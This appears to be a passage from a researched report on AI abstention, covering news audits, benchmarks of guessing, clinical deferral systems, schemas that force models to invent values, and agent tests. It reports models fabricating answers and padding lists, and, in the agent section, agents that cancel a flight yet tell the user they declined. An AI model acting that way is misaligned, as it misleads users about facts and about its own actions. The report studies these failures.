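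Preference training can reduce errors that raters recognise. Kalai and colleagues note that it has reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It should work less well for obscure facts, where abstention would be most useful, because few raters can check them. A developer could address this by giving raters the correct answers, or by telling them to prefer an abstention to any answer they can't verify.

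### News audits over time

If these pressures make models answer more, audits that repeat the same test should show fewer non-answers over time. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests chatbots with prompts about false claims in the news. According to its text in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the ten leading chatbots stopped declining to answer within a year.

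| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the false claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard calls chatbots' growing tendency to answer everything a key factor in the increase in false claims. In 2024, chatbots declined 31 of every 100 prompts and repeated the false claim in 18 of the 69 they answered, or 26%. By a rough estimate, answering the other 31 with the same error rate would have added about 8 false claims per 100 prompts, roughly half of the actual increase of 17.

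The newly answered prompts could explain the whole increase only if chatbots got 17 of those 31 wrong, which is possible because they may have declined the prompts they found hardest. In that case, only 45% of the new answers were right. If repeating a false claim does as much harm as refuting one does good, answering those prompts did more harm than good.

But a greater willingness to answer can't explain Perplexity's errors. According to The Decoder, it declined no prompts and refuted every false claim in August 2024, then repeated 46.67% of those it was tested on a year later. It was one of ten chatbots, but it accounts for more than a quarter of the increase in the average rate of repeating false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had also given chatbots access to the web during the year, which could expose them to false stories. The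 claims also change between audits, and later ones may have been harder to recognise as false.

However, a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC shows that errors can fall while chatbots answer more. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As reports that refusals fell from 3% in 2024 to almost zero. Over roughly the same period, the share of answers to BBC-related questions with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. The three-point drop in refusals was too small, though, to affect the error rate much either way.

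The audits suggest that the decline in non-answers caused some, but not all, of the errors NewsGuard recorded. More recent results are somewhat better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time in January. NewsGuard tested the chatbots again in May, but each quarterly edition covers only 10 false claims, so one or two persuasive ones can shift the average.

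Audits can discourage abstention. NewsGuard's report for June 2025 counted both false claims and non-answers in its 40% "fail rate". A chatbot could lower that rate by replacing every "I don't know" with a guess, as long as some guesses were right. The EBU and BBC's guide for developers also lists refusing legitimate news questions as a fault, although they list an over-confident tone as a fault too.

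People who leave a chatbot after it declines to answer may not find a more reliable source. In tests that reporters ran with NewsGuard for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge a false narrative at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

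### How much current models guess

Leading models now differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. The benchmark reports how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

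| Model | Guessed when it didn't answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, out of those it doesn't get right. It doesn't measure the share of all answers that are false. A model with a 59% rate that gets 90 of 100 questions right gives about six wrong answers, while a model with an 11% rate that gets 40 right gives about seven. The rate also doesn't show how often a model abstains when it could have answered correctly, so Gemini 4 Argon's 4% could reflect good judgement or many such abstentions.

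The spread shows that benchmarks and votes don't lead every developer to the same result. Google competes on the same leaderboards as OpenAI and Anthropic, yet both of its models in the table guess far less often.

### Do models that guess less lose users?

In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, a September 2025 article in The Conversation, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that better benchmarks wouldn't be enough. He suggests that consumers would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. He makes an exception for critical business uses, where errors cost more than caution.

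One reply is that a chatbot may not need to abstain nearly that often. Many requests are for writing, coding or summarising, and a web search can settle many factual ones. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA, but that benchmark consists of hard factual questions. A model that responds to stated penalties for wrong answers could also guess at a trivia question and abstain on a question about a drug dose. Most of the AVA users interviewed welcomed its abstentions, though they had chosen it for reliable evidence.

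Nobody seems to have published usage data comparing how many users stay with models that guess often and models that rarely do. The closest evidence is Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which measures how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used logs from 15 models to compare how often users sent another message in each case.

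He analysed each model separately in each set of conversations, and 13 of these combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, it had no clear effect. In one of those six, involving GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

Simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate how much refusals drive users away. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. After Kireyev adjusted for the prompt, the gap shrank to three points and was no longer statistically significant, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the reply. A developer who relied on the raw logs might therefore train away refusals that were driving away few users.

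Kireyev studied mostly older models and prompts with some risk of harm, so most of the refusals were probably for safety. He also measured whether people continued a conversation, not whether they came back another day. Someone who stops after "I don't know" may have gone to a better source, as the designer intended.

Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of customers who left for good did so after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. But customers who stayed may have experienced just as many failures. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to estimate market shares and found that strict refusal policies help weaker open models compete for risky prompts. They estimated those shares from a model of users' choices rather than from records of people switching.

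Developers could test Xing's prediction by giving some users a version that abstains more and tracking who returns over several months. Kireyev points out that similar experiments on safety refusals raise ethical problems, because the developer would have to answer risky prompts that it normally refuses. An experiment on abstention would mostly avoid these problems, since the new version would only withhold doubtful answers.

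## Making an abstention cheap to act on and readable by software

Even if a developer releases a model that abstains, people will override it when each abstention costs them too much. Designers can lower that cost, but an abstention helps only if five things go right in turn:

1. The system abstains on the cases it would get wrong.
2. It gives the reason.
3. It offers a next step.
4. The case reaches a person or program able to take that step.
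5. Somebody records the abstention and what followed.

Researchers have tested some of these links much more than others.

### When the system abstains on the wrong cases

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. The models abstained when their predictions had high entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a predicted probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

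Letting the models abstain often made them worse. Without abstention, MedFuse, a model that combines health records with chest X-rays, estimated a higher risk for a patient with a condition than for one without it about 74% of the time. With abstention, that figure averaged about 71% across the possible abstention thresholds.

The usual check, calibration error across all patients, would have missed the problem. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. MedFuse's was only about 2 percentage points overall, but 49 points among patients who had the condition in question.

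The 49-point figure partly reflects how rare a condition is and how hard it is to detect, because even a perfectly calibrated model can do badly on this measure. Suppose 10% of patients have an illness and a model gives everyone a 10% risk. Its probabilities are right overall but 90 points too low for the patients who are ill.

Ill patients with a low predicted risk are still in danger. A predicted risk of 10% looks like a fairly confident negative, so the system may answer, while a patient with a predicted risk of 50% goes to a doctor. Better wording or a faster review queue can't help the ill patient at 10% if the system doesn't abstain.

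Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised MedFuse's average from 71% to 76%, but the gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant. The change also raised the overall calibration error from about 2 points to 5, so a developer who looked only at calibration error would have rejected it. Lechuga López and colleagues used a single intensive-care dataset, so other tasks may not show the same pattern. Designers can check for it by counting errors among the cases their system answers, separately for each condition that would be serious to miss.

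### Choosing a next step

In experiments, giving people a reason for an abstention raised their satisfaction when abstentions were rare. None of those experiments tested whether a reason helps people choose what to do next, although different reasons call for different steps.

| Next step | Suits an abstention caused by | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | An ambiguous request | People check the final answer less |
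| Partial answer with the gap marked | Evidence for only part of the answer | A reader or program overlooks the gap |
| Search or further test | Evidence that exists but that the system lacks | A delay that adds no evidence |
| Human review | A case that someone else can judge better | Staff time and the reviewer's own errors |

According to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a clarifying question is ideal when the model would otherwise answer wrongly, the user can supply the missing information, the model can't find it elsewhere, and the model has the facts to answer once the question is clear. The model should ask if its possible answers differ because it interprets the question in several ways, and abstain if they differ because its facts are inconsistent.

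Models seldom respond with a clarifying question, even when they can detect that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that 80% to 95% of responses contained an answer but no clarifying question or refusal.

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant that asked them with one that didn't, in an experiment with 180 participants and six everyday decisions. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied. But people then spent less time reviewing the response and accepted more responses unchanged, including ones that broke a constraint they had stated. They accepted such errors more often when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision. The questions were about people's preferences, not missing evidence, so the effect after an abstention could differ.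 To counter the effect, a designer could have the assistant list each constraint beside the part of the answer that meets it.

It also matters what happens if nobody answers the agent's question. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for how people and AI agents should share work, gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a colleague a question with set options and uses a default if no reply comes in time. If the default were "cancel both", the agent would be acting on a guess whenever nobody replied. Waiting is the safer default for a step that is hard to undo.

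A partial answer spares the user from starting again. People liked the vague partial answers that chatbots gave in place of safety refusals, but nobody seems to have run user tests on partial answers that openly mark what is missing.

A search or further test helps only if it can bring in new evidence. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes checks between an agent and its tools, including one that looks up a system's state up to five more times, half a second apart. Repeating the lookup makes sense for a server that is still starting up, but asking a model the same question five times gives it no new evidence.

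### CoDoC and deferral to clinicians

Most selective systems abstain when they are unsure, whether or not anyone else would do better. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind and Google Research developed for medical images, instead learns when a clinician is more likely to be right than the AI. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score between 0 (certainly no disease) and 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's reading, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It uses them as follows:

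1. It compares how accurate the AI and the clinicians were at each level of the AI's score.
2. It finds the ranges in which the AI was more accurate, which are typically the very low and very high scores.
3. When a new case arrives, it accepts the AI's reading if the score lies in one of those ranges and defers to a clinician otherwise.

CoDoC doesn't need the images, and a few hundred past cases are typically enough to train it, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product that it can't modify. CoDoC estimates both the chance that the AI is right (*p* in the earlier formula) and the chance that the reviewer is right (*q*), while an ordinary threshold uses only *p*.

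*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) compares CoDoC with a British breast cancer screening programme in which two people read each mammogram and an arbitrator settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% without missing more cases, for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

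*Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), another account of the work, reports that the AI alone did much worse on a new population. After training on only 40 cases from that population, the deferral system outperformed both the AI and the clinicians.

These results all come from retrospective data. The researchers combined AI scores with readings that clinicians had already made, so no clinician read an image knowing that an AI had deferred on it. In the study of respiratory failure, a deferral notice led clinicians to miss more treatments. Clinicians might also read differently if an AI handled the easy images and left them the hard ones. Dvijotham and Cemgil acknowledge that hospitals and manufacturers must learn how clinicians' behaviour changes before using technology like CoDoC.

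A system can also defer too often. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues combined AI models with assessments that 66 doctors had made of ovarian tumours on ultrasound. Results improved as the AI handed its least certain cases to the doctors, then worsened once it handed over cases that it judged better than they did. One version did best when the AI answered 60% of cases, and another when it answered 95%.

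At hospitals and on scanners absent from the AI's training data, the combination needed more help from doctors to do well. A threshold that works at one hospital may therefore be too low at another, so Konuk and colleagues recommend collecting local data to set it.

In *Selective prediction for extracting unstructured clinical data*, Swaminathan, Lopez and colleagues (2022) used models to extract facts from pathology reports and deferred the uncertain reports to people. This reduced manual work by 57% to 95%, depending on the fact. For glioblastoma, a brain cancer, deferral raised the share of patients without the disease whom the models classified correctly from 79% to 96%. Because people also labeled the training data, the results give little evidence of how often human readers get the hard reports wrong.

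These studies assume that a reviewer is available and will look at the case. No published trial seems to have compared the results of sending the same kind of abstention to different people, such as a nurse on site and a specialist elsewhere. The low attendance after unreadable eye scans in Pennsylvania suggests how much can go wrong when a case is handed over.

### What an operator sees

Suppose an organisation processes 1,000 cases a day. Its system abstains on 15% of them, and each abstention takes a reviewer six minutes. The operator considers lowering the threshold so that the system abstains on 5%.

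| Per day | Abstains on 15% | Abstains on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to review | 150 | 50 |
| Review time | 15 hours | 5 hours |
| Newly answered cases | – | 100 |
| Errors among them | – | 30 |

The change saves 10 hours, or 600 minutes, of staff time. If reviewers would have got all 100 newly answered cases right, the change adds 30 errors, and review had taken 20 minutes for each error it avoided. If they would have got 10 of the 100 wrong, the change adds only 20 errors, and review had taken 30 minutes for each.

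Whether saving 20 minutes per error is worthwhile depends on the consequences of the errors. If staff later need 45 minutes to correct each one, 30 errors will take 22.5 hours, more than twice the time saved. If the errors are wrong tags on photographs that few people will ever look for, the lower threshold is probably better.

An operator who sees only the hours will lower the threshold in both situations. The saving appears in that day's staffing figures, while the errors look like ordinary answers and may be discovered weeks later in another department. The last 50 abstentions are the cases the system is least sure about. An operator looking only at hours would eliminate these too, to save another five hours. If the system then got 25 of them wrong, the organisation would have saved only 12 minutes of work for each error.

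Auditing 10 of the newly answered cases each day would take an hour and find about three errors, so the operator would have a fair estimate of the error rate within two weeks.

The organisation could also save the 10 hours without lowering the threshold. If each abstention included its reason, the relevant passage and a note of what was missing, a reviewer might need two minutes instead of six. The 150 reviews would then take five hours, and there would be no extra errors as long as the faster reviews were just as accurate.

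### Forms with no place for "I don't know"

Developers often have a model fill in a form instead of writing a reply. The form is usually in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data so that other programs can read it. A schema lists the fields and the values they accept. If a required field has no value for "unknown", a model that doesn't know the answer must guess or violate the schema.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but without the text of the replies, and asked how people were reacting. Any description of the reaction therefore had to be made up. The table shows how often models made one up.

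| Model | In prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form without that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. GPT-5.5, for example, almost always answered honestly in prose but never did when the form didn't allow an honest answer. The form made much less difference for most of the open models, because they invented a reaction at least 82% of the time in prose too.

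Haiku scored 0%, but it refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose, which a program expecting JSON would treat as a crash. Only GPT-5.5 with the "insufficient evidence" option avoided both inventions and broken forms.

Adding an "unknown" value is an easy fix, but it works only for some models. In a stricter test, software forced five open models to follow a form that included the option. In 203 attempts, they never used it for the overall sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. When the form required an answer, separately telling six models not to infer sentiment also failed to help four of them. Developers need to test whether their own model uses the option before they rely on it.

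Even an honest "I don't know" can cause errors in software if the model writes it in a field meant for data. Usman also gave models records of customer calls that nobody had transcribed. Where the form required a quotation from the customer, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available. A person would understand this, but a program that copies the field into a report would print it as the customer's own words. The same forms required the model to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it made one up every time.

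Some systems require models to fill in a field even when they can't find the value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting information from images, has models choose the first item on the list if a required field has a fixed list and no default. If a real system used this rule and its list began with "approved", it would mark every unreadable application as approved.

Requiring a minimum number of items has a similar effect. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open models to list items such as requests or medications from 558 real documents. When a document contained fewer items than the schema's minimum, displaying the minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. For an email with one request and a schema that required at least three, a model returned the request, an ordinary sentence and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

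A check that each entry appears in the document would miss about half of the padded entries. Telling models that fewer items were fine removed the extra padding on average, but the models then missed more genuine items. When software enforced the minimum, allowing "N/A" reduced the share of padded lists from 90% to 51%.

Software can also override a model's answer and push it to guess, without any person involved. When a model gives an honest list that is too short for the program, some software sends it the error message and asks again. Barali and Paudel found that these retries made padding far more common in every run they tested. With Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 10% to 69%.

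### A record that software can act on

An abstention meant for software needs its own fields, so that no program has to interpret a sentence. Suppose a research assistant has a country's school enrolment for 2020 but not for 2024. It could answer a request for the later figure like this:

```json
{
  "status": "abstained",
  "value": null,
  "reason": "insufficient_evidence",
  "missing_evidence": "School enrolment for 2024",
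  "next_step": "search_national_statistics"
}
```

A program reads the status first and uses the value only if the status is "answered". A null value prevents the program from treating an abstention as an enrolment of zero. The reason determines where the case goes: an ambiguous request returns to the user, missing evidence leads to a search, and conflicting evidence goes to a reviewer. The schema should require a value only when the status is "answered", because requiring one for an abstention would again pressure the model to guess.

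Nobody seems to have tested this exact record. The closest example is from Claude Opus 4.8 in the customer-call test. When the form left no honest option, the model returned valid JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program that expected the original form would still have failed, but an engineer could have seen why.

*CHAP* describes a similar message for agents. The agent declares that it is abstaining and gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a lack of authority. The system records this and passes the case to a suitable person or group.

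A record should also distinguish information the document doesn't contain from information the model didn't look for. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, does this by separating explicitly empty fields from fields absent from the output. Filling a field that should be empty counts as a hallucination, and leaving out a value the document contains counts as an omission. If software treats both kinds of blank alike, users can't tell a justified abstention from an oversight.

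### Agents that work in several steps

When an agent passes results from one step of a long task to the next, the uncertainty behind a result can be lost. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a component which receives only an earlier component's output can look for signs of trouble, but it can't recover the uncertainty that shaped the original decision. For example, one program might choose between two customers with the same name on weak evidence, then pass on a single customer number that looks as reliable as any other. If it also passed on a record of the uncertainty, the next program could check before issuing a refund.

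*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that errors can compound over these steps. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. False abstentions also add up. An agent that stops needlessly at 3% of steps will interrupt about a quarter of its ten-step tasks. Designers therefore have to decide which steps justify a pause, rather than make every step more cautious. A pause is easier to justify before a payment than before a search.

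*AgentAbstain* tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model should complete one task and abstain on the other, which differs by a single problem such as a missing detail or a failed tool. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of those they should abstain on.

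When an agent should have abstained, it could fail in three ways:

- In 19.7% of runs, it carried on and never said that anything was wrong.
- In 17.8%, it held back from the harmful step but didn't say that it was abstaining, so the user had nothing to act on.
- In 2.6%, it took the step and then told the user that it had declined.

The rarest failure may be the most harmful, because the user believes nothing has happened. For example, several models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

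In 74% of the failures that arose during a task, the agent had already received a result that revealed the problem and went ahead anyway, so more information would not have prevented them. This is a reason to put checks outside the model. *Designing for Doubt* proposes three, which confirm before an agent acts that all required details are present, that the system is in the expected state, and that the user has explicitly authorised the step. A separate model judges authorisation from the conversation alone, without access to the agent's reasoning.

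Such checks can also block legitimate work. Of the paper's 144 simulated scenarios, 120 are hazardous and only 24 are safe, so one wrongly blocked task would change the measured rate of false abstentions by about four percentage points. An organisation would need to test many more routine cases to know how often the checks would interrupt its staff.

### What to log

Recording abstentions helped the team behind the research assistant AVA, who used the questions AVA had left unanswered to decide which reports to add. Five measures would show how well the rest of the process works, but no deployment seems to have published all five.

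| Measure | How to collect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| False abstentions | Store the withheld guess and compare it with the final result | Cases that nobody resolves |
| Re-asking | Flag similar questions soon after an abstention, and note whether they add new details | Questions put to a colleague |
| Switching | Record handoffs to other tools, and ask a sample of users what they did next | Searches that users forget or don't mention |
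| Time to resolution | Measure the time from the abstention to an accepted answer | Cases that users drop, unless the log counts them separately |
| Outcome after abstention | Record whether the case ended right, wrong or unresolved | Errors that surface late |

The stored guess should stay hidden from reviewers until they have decided, so that it can't sway them. Abandoned cases should also be counted separately. If users resolve 80 of 100 abstentions in ten minutes each and abandon the other 20, reporting only the ten-minute average makes the fallback look better than it is.

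The measures are more useful together. Frequent re-asking and many false abstentions suggest that the threshold is too strict. If users re-ask often but most of the withheld guesses were wrong, the threshold is probably sound, and the designer should improve the explanation or the next step. *CHAP* likewise treats a high abstention rate as a possible sign of missing tools, gaps in the knowledge base or unclear policies.

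Operators also need outcomes for a random sample of the cases the system answered. Without them, an abstention log would record the delays that abstentions cause but not the errors that a lower threshold lets through.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some AI systems to support human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers high-risk systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

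- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically;
- interpret its output correctly.

Article 14 does not mention abstention. Its wording would let an overseer set aside an answer and decide the case without the system and, on a natural reading, do the same with an abstention. It does not say that the overseer may see the guess the system withheld. A provider that displays such guesses would have to consider automation bias, since people may follow them despite a warning. The requirement on interpretation also matters for abstention, because clinicians may take a system's silence as a negative finding.

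These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
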